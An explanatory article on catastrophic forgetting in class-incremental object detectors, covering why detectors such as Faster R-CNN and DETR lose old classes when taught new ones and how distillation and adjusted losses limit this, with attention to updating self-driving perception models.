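# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental object detectors, and the risk of updating a vehicle's perception model

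## What does it mean to teach an object detector a new class?

An object detector takes an image, or a scan from a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), and returns boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars and many driver-assistance systems rely on detectors to locate what is around them. Training fixes the list of classes, so a detector that never had labelled examples of e-scooters has no output for them. The easiest way to add a class is to continue training the existing model on examples of that class alone. The model then usually learns the new class but loses much of its ability to detect the old ones. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for this sharp loss of performance on what a network learned earlier, caused by training it on something new.

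Carmakers send new software to cars they have already sold, and an update that teaches the detector to recognize one kind of road user might make it worse at detecting another. The effect is large and easy to reproduce in the laboratory, but finding out whether it has ever reached a car on the road requires different evidence.

### The parts of a detector

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the two-stage detector that much of the research on forgetting still starts from. First, a convolutional network called the backbone, or feature extractor, turns the image into a coarse grid of numbers describing what is at each place. A small region proposal network then slides over this grid. At every position it scores nine template boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. Each "objectness" score is the estimated probability that the box holds an object of any kind.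 A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, giving over 20,000 anchors per image, but only a few hundred of the best go on to the second stage. There, a head uses the features inside each proposed region to assign a class or the label "background" and to adjust the edges of the box. A last step deletes near-duplicate boxes.

The detector learns its objectness score from the labels. During training, an anchor counts as an object if it overlaps a labelled box closely, and as background if it overlaps every labelled box only slightly. Anchors in between have no effect. An anchor can therefore count as background even when it covers an object, if nobody drew a box around that object.

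One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family skip the proposals and classify every grid position directly. They are often faster and somewhat less accurate, according to *Continual Object Detection*, a review by Menezes, de Moura and colleagues (2022).

The other relevant design is the transformer detector. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which uses neither anchors nor the deletion of duplicates. DETR keeps the backbone but passes its grid to a transformer, an architecture from machine translation in which every part of the input can draw on every other part. The transformer also receives a fixed number of "object queries", learned vectors that work as empty slots. For each slot, the model predicts either one box with a class or "no object".

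The detector has far more slots than there are objects to find (images in the COCO dataset contain seven labelled objects on average), so most slots should end up empty. Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one slot, using an algorithm that searches for the best overall match. A slot matches an object well if it gives the right class a high probability and puts its box near the labelled one. Training then pushes every unpaired slot towards "no object". Because there are so many unpaired slots, Carion and colleagues cut their weight in the classification part of the training loss by a factor of ten. "No object" plays the same role as "background" in the older design and depends on the labels in the same way.

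### Ways to add a class

The safe way to add a class is joint training, which means training the detector on data for all the classes, old and new, together. The result is also the usual upper reference for methods that need less data or computation.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing model, adds an output for the new class and continues training on the new data alone. Because nothing protects the old classes, this method is the baseline for measuring forgetting. A more cautious method freezes the old network's weights and trains only the added output. The detector must then recognize the new class from features it learned for other purposes. A third method trains a separate detector for each new class and merges the results, but then every detector has to process every image.

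Developers avoid retraining a detector on everything partly because it takes more time and labelling. *RILOD* (2019) describes a system for adding classes on small devices. In its test on images of kitchen objects, an update that used just ten stored examples per old class ran 38 times faster than training on all the data, but lost about 4% in accuracy. Joint training also needs every class labelled in every image. Adding "e-scooter" properly means going back through the old street scenes to label the scooters that nobody marked the first time.

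Retraining for each new class can also require access to large amounts of previously annotated data, as Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *CL3DOD*, a study of LiDAR detectors for driving. *RICO* (Neuwirth–Trapp, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) gives privacy as another reason to avoid such retraining, and street images show faces and number plates. A company that bought its detector from a supplier may never have had the original images. It is less clear how far these reasons apply to a large car maker, which presumably keeps its training data. For such a firm, the cost of labelling and computing is probably a bigger concern than missing data.

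### From sums to horses

The term "catastrophic forgetting" comes from psychology. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums involving the number one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on sums involving the number two. After a single round of practice on the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. It even got worse at 2+1 and 1+2, which were in both sets.

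In a second experiment, the network easily learned two lists of paired items when it practised them together, but forgot the first list when it learned them in sequence. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, overtrained the first list and froze some of the connections, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff found the same pattern in both small and large networks that modelled recognition memory. Psychologists saw this as a flaw in a theory of human learning, because people do not normally forget how to add one to a number when they learn to add two.

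Detection got its own version in Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2017), in *Incremental Learning of Object Detectors without Catastrophic Forgetting*, the paper that started this branch of research. It opens with a picture of a person on horseback. A detector with three classes, "person" among them, puts a box around the rider. After further training on images of the new class "horse", the same detector puts a box around the horse and none around the rider. The rider is in plain view, and nobody set out to change anything about the class "person". (The paper's remedy, which ties the new model's outputs to those of the old one, became the starting point for most later methods.)

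The picture also shows how detection differs from image classification. A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector has to handle old and new classes in the same scene. For example, people often appear together with horses or e-scooters.

### Scoring a detector

To measure how much a detector has forgotten, researchers first have to decide when a predicted box counts as correct. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. That prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

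Average precision, or AP, then sums up the detector's performance on one class. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five "pedestrian" boxes. From most to least confident, they are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are hits, and recall is the share of pedestrians found so far. At the first and second hits, precision is 1. At the third hit, it is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which contributes 0. The average over the four pedestrians is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or an AP of 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. (Benchmarks differ a little in how they smooth the precision-recall curve.) If the same detector has an AP of 85 for cars, its mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is 77.

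The mAP depends heavily on the IoU threshold. PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 20 everyday classes, uses a threshold of 0.5, whereas the 80-class COCO benchmark averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Shmelkov and colleagues scored the same jointly trained model both ways on COCO and got 38.1 at 0.5 and 22.6 averaged over the range. Because the mAP is also a mean over classes, it can obscure the complete loss of one class. If one class out of ten drops from 70 to 0 while the rest stay the same, the mAP falls by only 7 points.

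### The class-incremental protocol

Class-incremental learning means training a model in stages that each add new classes, and testing it on all classes seen so far. Researchers usually simulate the arrival of new classes by hiding some of the labels in an existing dataset.

Names such as "19+1" give the number of classes added in each stage. In the 19+1 setting on PASCAL VOC, the first stage covers the first 19 classes in alphabetical order and the second adds "TV monitor". Shmelkov and colleagues trained the first stage on all images with at least one object from the 19 classes and ignored any other labels. For the second stage, they used all images with at least one TV monitor and ignored every label except "TV monitor", even when the image also showed a person or a sofa. The final test covered all 20 classes.

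More recent work uses the same scheme. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026) uses 19+1, 15+5 and 10+10 on VOC, and 40+40 and 70+10 on COCO, along with longer sequences such as 40+10×4, which is 40 classes followed by four batches of ten. Some papers replace the plus sign with a hyphen, which can be misleading because "70-10" means a single step of ten classes, while "40-10" in *YOLO-IOD* (2025) means the full 40+10×4 sequence.

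The versions also differ in whether stages can share images. In the 2017 version, the same image can appear in both stages with different labels. The newer version gives each stage its own images, and *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) prefers it as the more practical simulation of real use. *YOLO-IOD* proposes a new split of COCO to stop data from leaking between stages. All these versions only simulate a strict case, since the old labels exist and the experimenter chooses not to use them.

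New classes are only one kind of change. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, separate class-incremental from domain-incremental learning, where the problem stays the same but the conditions change. One of their examples is learning to drive in different weather. In their third type, task-incremental learning, the model always knows which task it faces, which a detector on the road does not. The domain-incremental benchmark in *RICO* keeps the same three classes (person, bicycle and vehicle) across 15 settings that include daytime streets, night, fog and snow, fisheye lenses and thermal cameras. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a study of drone detection with thermal cameras, likewise distinguishes class-incremental detection, which adds new classes on the same kind of images, from domain-incremental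 detection, which changes the images but keeps the classes.

A detector can forget in either setting. An update to a car's detector could easily combine the two, for example by adding a new class using footage from a new city and a new camera.

### Forgetting, intransigence and the trade-off between them

Write m(k, j) for the mAP on the classes of stage j after training through stage k. Average forgetting after stage k is then the mean drop since each group of classes was new:

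F(k) = [1 / (k − 1)] × Σ [ m(j, j) − m(k, j) ], summed over j = 1 to k − 1.

Khan and colleagues use this form. A detector that scored 80 on its first classes and 60 on them after the second stage has an average forgetting of 20. A negative value means the detector's scores on the old classes improved. *Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle in Long-Incremental 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to each class separately, comparing its score when it was first introduced with its current score.

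Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) originally defined forgetting slightly differently in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, as the best earlier score minus the present score. In their example, accuracy on a task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages, so forgetting is 0.3 measured from the best score but 0.2 measured from the first. *RICO* uses the older definition, so forgetting scores from different papers are not always the same quantity.

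Chaudhry and colleagues also named the opposite failure. Intransigence is a model's inability to learn the new material, and they measure it against a reference model that had access to all the data so far. If m*(k) is the reference model's score on the newest classes, then

I(k) = m*(k) − m(k, k), and lower is better.

In *RICO* the subtraction runs the other way, with an average over all stages and a reference trained jointly on the complete sequence:

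IM(k) = [1 / k] × Σ [ m(j, j) − m*(j) ], summed over j = 1 to k, and higher is better.

Khan and colleagues use this second convention. If a model scores 8 points below joint training on a new class, its intransigence for that class is +8 under one formula and −8 under the other.

Many papers report only the gap between the final model and a jointly trained one, and *Focus, Align, and Sustain* presents that gap as its measure of forgetting. The gap is useful, but it combines what the model lost with what it never learned. Menezes and colleagues therefore compute it separately for old and new classes. They also warn that the gap means little unless both models were trained with the same set-up, which was not the case in most papers they reviewed.

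The separation matters because the two failures pull against each other. Researchers speak of stability, the retention of old knowledge, and plasticity, the capacity to take in new knowledge. A method that holds the weights close to their old values forgets less and learns less. One that lets them move freely does the reverse. The simple baselines of Shmelkov and colleagues in the 19+1 setting make this concrete:

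| Way of adding "TV monitor" | mAP, 19 old classes | AP, TV monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 68.4 | none |
| Fine-tuning | 25.0 | 52.1 |
| Old network frozen, new output trained | 69.1 | 41.6 |
| Joint training | 69.6 | 73.9 |

Fine-tuning to add one class wiped out well over half of the score on the old classes. Freezing preserved the old classes but left the new one more than 30 points below joint training. Some of that shortfall may be due to the training data, since the second stage had only a few hundred images and little variety in examples of things that are not TV monitors. When only the convolutional layers were frozen, the old classes fell to 53.5 and the new one reached just 43.1, both poor results.

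An average score can also hide the trade-off. In a second benchmark by Neuwirth-Trapp and colleagues, each of eight stages introduces a new class and a new kind of image, and the labels for earlier classes remain available. A model trained with plain fine-tuning and one that also trained on a stored quarter of the earlier images both ended with an average mAP of 37.5. The plain fine-tuned model lost 8.6 points to forgetting, compared with 2.2 for the other, but scored nearly 6 points higher on newly introduced material.

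## Why does a detector lose the classes it already knew?

Training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce its error on the current images. If only the TV monitors in those images are labelled, the error does not rise when the detector stops finding sofas. In some images it even falls, because an unlabelled sofa counts as background. Any neural network trained in stages lacks feedback on what it learned earlier, but unlabelled objects from old classes are a problem specific to detection.

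### Shared weights

A detector's classes share almost all of its weights. The backbone's features for wheels or straight edges feed into the scores for cars, buses and bicycles, and only the last layer has weights that belong to a single class. When training on a new class such as e-scooters changes the backbone, it also changes the features that the last layer receives for a bicycle. Even if the bicycle weights in that layer stay the same, they may give the wrong score, because they fit features that the backbone no longer produces.

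How much damage this does depends on how the old and new images pull on the weights. The gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training takes a small step against it. Write g_new for the gradient on the new images, g_old for the gradient on the old ones and η for the step size. One step on the new images then changes the error on the old images by roughly

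−η × (g_old · g_new),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients mostly agree, the old classes improve along with the new one. If they conflict, the old error rises. Joint training includes both gradients, so it can settle on a compromise. In fine-tuning g_old never enters the calculation, and whatever happens to the old classes happens by accident.

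*Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle in Long-Incremental 3D Object Detection* derives an upper limit on the damage from the same reasoning:

rise in old error ≤ Σ [ η K W ‖g_new‖ + ½ L η² ‖g_new‖² ], summed over the updates.

Here ‖g_new‖ is the length of the new gradient, and W is a distance between the old and new training data. The constants K and L measure how sharply the gradient changes with the data and with the weights, respectively. If the old and new data were identical, W would be zero and only the second term would remain, which accounts for steps that overshoot. The formula gives an upper bound, and actual forgetting can be far below it. W compares images together with their labels, so in detection it grows when the new data leaves pedestrians unlabeled, even if the images stay the same.

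### Missing annotations

When developers add vans to a street detector and label only the vans, the new training pictures still contain unlabelled pedestrians. Faster R-CNN treats any proposed region that matches no labelled box as background, so it trains on those pedestrians as examples of background. In *Modeling Missing Annotations for Incremental Learning in Object Detection*, Cermelli, Geraci and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier research had focused on protecting old knowledge in general and had overlooked this effect.

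A small calculation shows how strong it is. Suppose that, at the start of the new stage, the detector gives a region containing a pedestrian a probability of 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.05 for "background" and 0.05 for "van". The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target class. The detector computes its probabilities from one raw score per class, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each raw score is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the target.

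| Target for the region | Loss | Gradient on "pedestrian" | Gradient on "background" | Gradient on "van" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "background" (label missing) | 3.0 | +0.90 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| "pedestrian" (label present) | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Because training moves against the gradient, the missing label pushes the pedestrian score down and the background score up. The downward push on the pedestrian score is nine times as strong as the upward push a correct label would give. If steps of size 1 acted directly on the scores, the probability of "pedestrian" would fall from 0.90 to 0.67 after one step and to 0.37 after two, when "background" would lead with 0.55. Real training changes weights instead of scores and takes much smaller steps, but it goes through a great many regions, and each image with an unlabeled pedestrian trains the model to ignore pedestrians.

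The push is also strongest for the objects that the old model recognized best. A patch of empty road that already scores 0.97 for "background" gives a gradient of only −0.03 on that score, so it barely changes the model. A clearly visible pedestrian changes the model much more because its background score starts low.

Cermelli and colleagues point out that the same mechanism also harms classes added later. If the original training images contained unlabelled vans, the first stage trained the detector to treat vans as background, and the second stage has to undo that. Their remedy is a loss that lets an unlabelled region count as background or as any previously learned class. Transformer detectors have the same weakness, with "no object" in place of "background".

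Peng, Zhao and Lovell (2020) found in *Faster ILOD* that the region proposal network was surprisingly robust to forgetting, even though it learns from the same incomplete labels. If it stopped proposing regions around pedestrians, no later part of the detector could recover them. Shmelkov and colleagues avoided this risk in 2017 by taking their proposals from a separate, fixed algorithm.

Peng and colleagues base their explanation on anchor counts. In a picture of a person and a horse, their set-up produced 8,874 usable anchors. With only the horse labelled, 7,476 counted as background, and just 4 of those (0.05%) closely covered the person. With only the person labelled, 22 of 8,705 background anchors (0.25%) covered the horse. The proposal network trains on a random sample of 256 anchors per image, so in the first case the sample would include one of the four mislabelled anchors about once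 in eight passes. They conclude that the main harm comes from a shortage of positive examples. However, their detector was partly protected because they trained it to reproduce the old model's final outputs, and that training signal also reaches the proposal network.

The second-stage classifier is more exposed to missing labels because it trains on the regions that the proposal network picks as likely objects, and an unlabelled pedestrian will often be among them.

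Pseudo-labels give a rough measure of how much of the forgetting comes from missing labels. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* reports the AP of a transformer detector on its first 70 COCO classes before and after it learned ten more. AP fell from 48.0 to 0.0 with plain fine-tuning, but only to 32.4 when the old model first filled in boxes for the old classes, so the pseudo-labels preserved about two thirds of the original score. This could overstate the effect of missing labels, because a pseudo-label removes a false example of background but also adds a positive example of the old class, which would help even if missing labels did no harm. It could also understate the effect, because the old model overlooks some objects, and those remain unlabelled.

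Missing labels cannot be the whole explanation, because McCloskey and Cohen's network lost the sums it had learned even though every answer in its training set was correct.

### Competition between old and new classes

A correct label can also hurt an old class. Suppose the detector already knows trucks, and its first guess for a van is 0.70 "truck", 0.20 "background" and 0.10 "van". The correct label is "van", so the gradient on the truck score is +0.70. Training therefore weakens the link between "truck" and the van's features, many of which trucks share. In joint training, pictures of trucks would strengthen the link again, and the classifier would gradually learn to tell the two classes apart. Fine-tuning includes no labelled trucks, so nothing stops the truck score from falling.

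The class probabilities must add up to 1, so every region the classifier trains on changes the scores of all classes at once. The part that adjusts the edges of a box has no such constraint. To see whether this difference matters, researchers had to find out which part of a detector the forgetting occurs in.

### Taking Faster R-CNN apart

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector*, trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC in four stages of five classes each and saved the model after every stage. They used pseudo-labels throughout to reduce the effect of missing annotations. They then swapped parts and outputs between the saved models and measured how each swap changed the score.

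They first took the 1,000 best proposals per image from each saved model and counted how many objects had at least one proposal with an IoU of 0.5 or more. When they accepted proposals with any objectness score, the later models still found close to 100% of the objects from the first five classes. With stricter cut-offs, the later models did slightly worse than the first one.

To find out whether this slight decline mattered, Wu and colleagues ran the first model on the later models' proposals. Its mAP on the first five classes fell from 77.4 with its own proposals to 76.1 with those of the fourth model, which had gone through three further stages of training. The loss was small partly because the detector's second stage learns during training to correct rough boxes, so it can cope with somewhat worse proposals. In a separate test, a jointly trained detector still scored 74.5 instead of 76.4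 when they deleted every proposal that overlapped an object by more than 0.7. The proposal network even worked for classes it had never trained on, since the fourth model detected the last five classes well using proposals from earlier models.

To test the detector's second stage, Wu and colleagues passed the first model's proposals through each later model. In one version they replaced the later models' class decisions with the first model's, so that only the box adjustments could differ, and the mAP barely changed. In the other version each model made its own class decisions, and the mAP fell steeply with every training stage. The classes from the second and third training stages showed the same pattern. Elsewhere in the paper, a detector protected only by pseudo-labels had an mAP of 46.6 on the first five classes after all four training stages.

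Part of the fall from 77.4 to 46.6 would have happened without forgetting, because choosing among twenty classes is harder than choosing among the first model's five. A detector trained jointly on all twenty classes scored 73.6 on the same five, so a drop of around four points would be expected.

Wu and colleagues say they do not know why the classifier forgets and the box refinement does not, but they suggest that the stages may conflict in classification and not in box refinement. This is plausible, since fitting a box to a sheep is much like fitting one to a horse, while the classifier has to give different answers for animals that look alike. The detector's design may also contribute. Faster R-CNN, as Cermelli and colleagues describe it, predicts separate box coordinates for each class. Training on a labelled van therefore changes the box coordinates for "van" but not those for "truck",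 whereas it changes the classification scores of both.

The experiment covers one architecture and one dataset of 20 everyday classes. It also uses pseudo-labels, so it shows only where forgetting remains once most old objects have labels again. The proposals might deteriorate more under plain fine-tuning. Cermelli and colleagues expected them to fail in that case because the network would learn to give high objectness only to new classes.

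Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fill part of this gap in *DCA*. They used plain fine-tuning to train a transformer detector on new classes, then scored its boxes and its class decisions separately. The share of old-class objects it located fell from 94% to 87%, while its accuracy in naming them fell from 86% to 12%. In one picture, the detector still draws a good box around a bottle but labels it "potted plant", one of the new classes. So a very different architecture also kept most of its ability to locate objects and lost most of its ability to classify them.

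### Does the fault lie in the classifier or in the features?

These swap experiments do not establish that the last layer alone causes the forgetting. When Wu and colleagues passed the first model's proposals through a later model, both the classifier and the backbone supplying its features had changed.

Another of their experiments separates the two better. They limited how training could change the backbone and the layers that combine its features at different scales. In each layer, they allowed only weight changes ΔW for which xΔW is close to zero, where x is the layer's input from old images. The layer then gives nearly the same output for old images, and training can still change the weights in the remaining directions to learn new classes. Separately, they trained the classifier on a stored average feature for each old class.

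| Faster R-CNN after four stages of five classes | mAP, first five classes |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 |
| Pseudo-labels | 46.6 |
| Pseudo-labels and stored features for the classifier | 49.8 |
| Pseudo-labels and restricted backbone updates | 62.3 |
| All three | 65.9 |
| Joint training | 73.6 |

Stabilizing the features without changing the classifier recovered 15.7 points of the 27-point gap between pseudo-labels and joint training. Helping the classifier while the features kept changing recovered only 3.2. The loss appears in the classifier, but much of the cause seems to be earlier in the network, in the shared weights. Restricting changes to the features modestly reduced new learning, with mAP on the last five classes falling from 59.6 to 57.4.

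### Faulty matching in transformer detectors

Papers from 2026 have added explanations that depend on the type of detector. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* examines the matching algorithm in DETR-style models, which must assign every labelled object to a prediction slot, even if no predicted box is near the object. This happens often with a new class, because the model cannot yet detect it. The algorithm then picks the least bad slot, and training pushes the model to label a piece of road as a van. The paper calls this "background foregrounding". It is the reverse of a missing annotation, and it distorts both the background class and the object classes.

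To see how common the problem is, the researchers examined the pairs at the 40th pass through the data, while a detector trained on 70 COCO classes was learning ten more. The IoU between the predicted and labelled boxes was below 0.7 in 37.6% of the pairs for new classes and 5.7% of those for old classes. A box shifted by a fifth of its width falls below that threshold even though it still covers most of the object, so the share of pairs that land on background must be smaller.

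The evidence from the remedy is stronger. The researchers wrote a matcher that discards pairs with a low IoU (below 0.7 for old classes and 0.5 for new ones) and leaves those objects unpaired for the time being. With this matcher, the detector's AP on the old classes was 6.1 points higher than with the standard matcher when it learned 40 classes and then another 40, and 8.0 points higher when it learned 70 and then another ten. The new classes gained about six points in both cases. The gains were smaller on another transformer detector, where overall AP rose by 3.6 points. Since the new classes gained nearly as much as the old ones, the matcher probably improves training in general, which also helps the old classes.

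### Diluted gradients

*Focus, Align, and Sustain* studies the same kind of detector and attributes forgetting to what it calls gradient dilution. A typical model has 300 or more slots, so if an image contains five labelled objects, at least 295 slots produce gradients for "no object". The usual loss function reduces the weight of slots that the model already gets right, which normally limits the effect of the empty ones.

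The paper argues that the check fails at the start of a new stage, when the model's predictions are uncertain. In a simplified version of its formula, with a common setting of the loss, a slot that gives its object a probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.5³, or 0.125, to the total pull on the weights. An empty slot that wrongly gives some object a probability p contributes about p³. If p is 0.05, the 295 empty slots contribute 0.04 in total, against 0.6 from the five objects. If p rises to 0.2, the empty slots contribute 2.4, about four times as much as the objects.

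The pairing also changes from one pass to the next. The same object from an old class may be paired with one slot now and a different one later, so the updates meant to preserve it partly cancel out. The paper describes old classes shrinking towards their most typical examples too, as the detector learns to treat unusual and unlabelled members as background.

The researchers measured the first two effects during training and then added remedies one at a time. AP on the old classes went from 32.4 with pseudo-labels alone to 40.7 when the slots started from places in the image that resembled known classes. It reached 44.5 when they also tied the slots to those of the old model, and 46.9 when they added stored examples. (It had been 48.0 before the update.)

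*Focus, Align, and Sustain* calls dilution the root cause of the loss, which seems too strong because joint training of the same detector has just as many empty slots and does not wipe out any classes. Dilution can explain why a weak signal from the old classes gets lost during an update, but not why the signal is weak to begin with.

### Objects of a different size

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* has the clearest example of forgetting without missing labels. The detector, a version of YOLO, has a single class, "drone", which is labeled at every stage. It was trained on three sets of thermal images in turn. Most drones in the first set are of moderate size, while 88% of those in the third cover an area smaller than 16 by 16 pixels, and none are larger than 64 by 64.

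The mAP on the first set was 67.3 at the start, 64.0 after the second stage and 6.8 after the third. For the largest drones, it rose from 46.1 to 49.4 and then fell to 0.0, mostly during the first pass through the new data. Yet the weights changed less in the third stage than in the second. The average cosine similarity between the weights before and after training (1 means no change in direction) was 0.987 for the third stage and 0.935 for the second.

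The researchers therefore doubt that the new training simply overwrote the old knowledge. Before training on the third set, they measured the gradients it produced. The part of the detector responsible for the smallest objects received a strong gradient, while on the first set it had received almost none. The third set contained no large drones, so nothing reinforced the detector's ability to find them, and the tiny drones produced large corrections in layers that all sizes share. The researchers call this a gradient imbalance between object sizes and propose it as a possible mechanism for the forgetting.

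There are good reasons not to make a stronger claim. The third stage was a single run, with a different batch size and learning rate from the second, and only the second stage used knowledge distillation. The detector's largest anchor measured 26 by 14 pixels, so it was weak on large drones from the start. The results for small drones also do not fully fit an explanation based only on missing sizes. Drones between 16 and 32 pixels across made up 12% of the third set, but the mAP for them on the first set still fell from 55.9 to 6.0.

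A detector can behave very differently even if most of its weights have hardly moved. The trained weights still changed by around 12% of their length, and a change of that size can do a lot of harm if it goes in a direction that strongly affects the detector's output on the old images. Some layers also rescale their inputs using running averages of recent data, and these averages shifted about twice as much as the weights.

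### Rival explanations or parts of one?

Most of these accounts are compatible, because they describe different ways the same training signal can fail. To keep an old class, training has to include a signal that corrects the weights whenever they drift away from it. Fine-tuning removes that signal, and the shared weights make drift almost inevitable. Missing annotations replace it with a signal that moves the weights in the wrong direction. In a transformer detector, empty slots can outweigh whatever corrective signal remains, and bad matches can add false examples. The drone experiment suggests that the signal can also disappear for part of a class, such as its largest members, while the class as a whole keeps its labels.

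The accounts do conflict over how much each cause matters, and the evidence on that is thin. Most are supported mainly by the improvement a remedy brings, but a remedy can work for reasons its inventors didn't have in mind. In the two papers on transformer detectors, remedies based on different diagnoses led to nearly the same result. On the COCO test with 70 classes followed by ten, the improved matcher reached an overall AP of 43.4, and the remedies for diluted gradients reached 43.0 before the researchers added stored examples. Joint training gives 47.0. The two gains added in full would exceed that, so the remedies must be repairing some of the same damage. Neither paper tests the other's remedy, so it is unclear how much they overlap.

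Missing annotations are most likely the largest single cause of forgetting in class-incremental detection, since pseudo-labels alone preserved well over half of the old-class score on both COCO and VOC. The proportion could differ on driving data. Street scenes often show cars and pedestrians alongside the new class, so each image would contain more unlabelled old objects than an everyday photograph, and these would presumably do more harm.

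Over several updates, the causes also reinforce each other. *Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle* followed detectors through many stages on indoor 3D scans with 40 classes. Each stage took its pseudo-labels from the previous model. As that model forgot, it missed more old objects and mislabelled others, and the next model was trained on those mistakes. For an existing method built on pseudo-labels, the error on old classes rose from stage to stage while label quality fell.

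## Can old classes be kept without any old data?

A developer who has none of the old images still has the old detector. Running it on the new images gives boxes and scores for the old classes, and most methods that store no examples use these outputs in place of the missing labels. However, the old detector makes mistakes, and it can only respond to what the new images happen to contain.

### Distillation from a frozen copy

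Shmelkov and colleagues set the pattern in 2017. They made two copies of the trained detector and froze one of them. They gave the other copy outputs for the new class and trained all its layers on the new images. For each image, they took the 128 candidate regions (out of about 2,000) with the lowest background scores and drew 64 of them at random. On those regions, an extra loss penalized the second copy for departing from the frozen copy's outputs on the old classes:

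L_dist = [1 / (N × C)] × Σ [ (y_old − y_new)² + (t_old − t_new)² ], summed over the regions and the old classes.

N is the number of regions, here 64, and C is the number of old classes. The t terms are the corrections to the edges of each box. The y terms are the raw class scores for a region minus their average. Training minimizes the sum of L_dist and the ordinary detection loss on the new labels. This method, called knowledge distillation, trains a new model to reproduce an old model's outputs.

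Suppose the frozen copy gives a region raw scores of 5 for "pedestrian", 1 for "car" and 0 for "bicycle", while the new model gives 4, 3 and 2. After centring, the old model's scores are 3, −1 and −2, and the new model's are 1, 0 and −1. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, so the class part of the loss for this region is their mean, 2. If all three scores had risen by the same amount, this part of the loss would be zero, because only the differences between scores affect how the model ranks the classes.

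The scores are useful even where the old detector finds nothing, because they still show which old classes a region resembles most. But the choice of regions matters. When Shmelkov and colleagues sampled from all 2,000 regions, most of the sample was plain background, and accuracy on the old classes was noticeably lower.

| Way of adding "TV monitor" to 19 VOC classes | mAP, old classes | AP, TV monitor |
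|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 68.4 | none |
| Fine-tuning | 25.0 | 52.1 |
| All old layers frozen | 69.1 | 41.6 |
| Distillation | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Distillation, convolutional layers frozen | 68.7 | 43.2 |
| Distillation of class scores only | 68.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint training | 69.6 | 73.9 |

Distillation preserved the old classes almost as well as freezing did. The new class scored nearly 17 points higher than with freezing, but still more than 15 points below joint training. Scores for both the old and new classes were slightly higher without distilling the box corrections. That fits the later finding that forgetting hardly affects box refinement, although a test with one new class isn't conclusive.

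### When the old detector is confidently wrong

In *Re-examining Distillation for Continual Object Detection*, Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined why distillation limits performance on new classes. They trained *Faster ILOD*, which distils the backbone, the proposal network and the classifier, on ten VOC classes and then on another ten. The detector retained the old classes, but the new ones reached only 80% of their joint-training score on average, and tables, potted plants and TV monitors only about 60%. It misclassified 17.9% of the new-class objects it located, 84% of them as old classes.

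Dining tables illustrate the problem. "Chair" was among the first ten classes and "table" among the second ten, so the first-stage images contained many unlabelled tables next to labelled chairs, and the detector learned to score tables strongly as background. Their median raw background score after that stage was 7.4, compared with 0.9 for dogs, which never appeared with chairs. In the second stage, the human label trains the detector to classify a region as "table", while distillation trains it to keep classifying the same region as "background" or "chair".

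The squared error makes this conflict worse. If the new model must change a score by 8 to classify the table correctly, half the squared error is 32, which can outweigh the loss from the correct label. Verwimp and colleagues replaced it with the Huber loss, which is d²/2 for a difference d below some limit δ and δ × (d − δ/2) above it. With δ set to 1, a difference of 8 gives a loss of only 7.5. They also stopped distilling any region that overlapped a new label with an IoU above 0.5, because the old detector cannot correctly classify objects from a class it never learned. These changes consistently improved on *Faster ILOD*.

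### "Background or any old class"

Distillation on its own leaves another conflict in place, because the ordinary detection loss still treats every unlabelled pedestrian as background. Cermelli and colleagues changed that loss. For a region that matches no label, they use

loss = −ln( p_background + Σ p_old ), where the sum runs over all old classes.

The earlier pedestrian has probabilities of 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.05 for "background" and 0.05 for "van". The ordinary loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and the new one is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. The gradient on the pedestrian score changes from +0.90 to about −0.05, so a strong push downwards becomes a slight push upwards. Only the van score still goes down, as it should.

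This loss stops the damage but can't repair it. The loss is exactly the same for a region with 0.05 for "pedestrian" and 0.90 for "background", so it won't restore a pedestrian score eroded by changes in the shared weights. Cermelli and colleagues therefore kept distillation but made a matching change to it, using the old model's background probability as the target for the new model's combined probability of "background" and the new classes. Suppose the old model gives a van 0.95 for "background" and the new model gives it 0.90 for "van" and 0.05 for "background". Ordinary cross-entropy distillation would give this correct answer a loss of 0.95 × 3.0, or about 2.8, while the revised version gives about 0.05.

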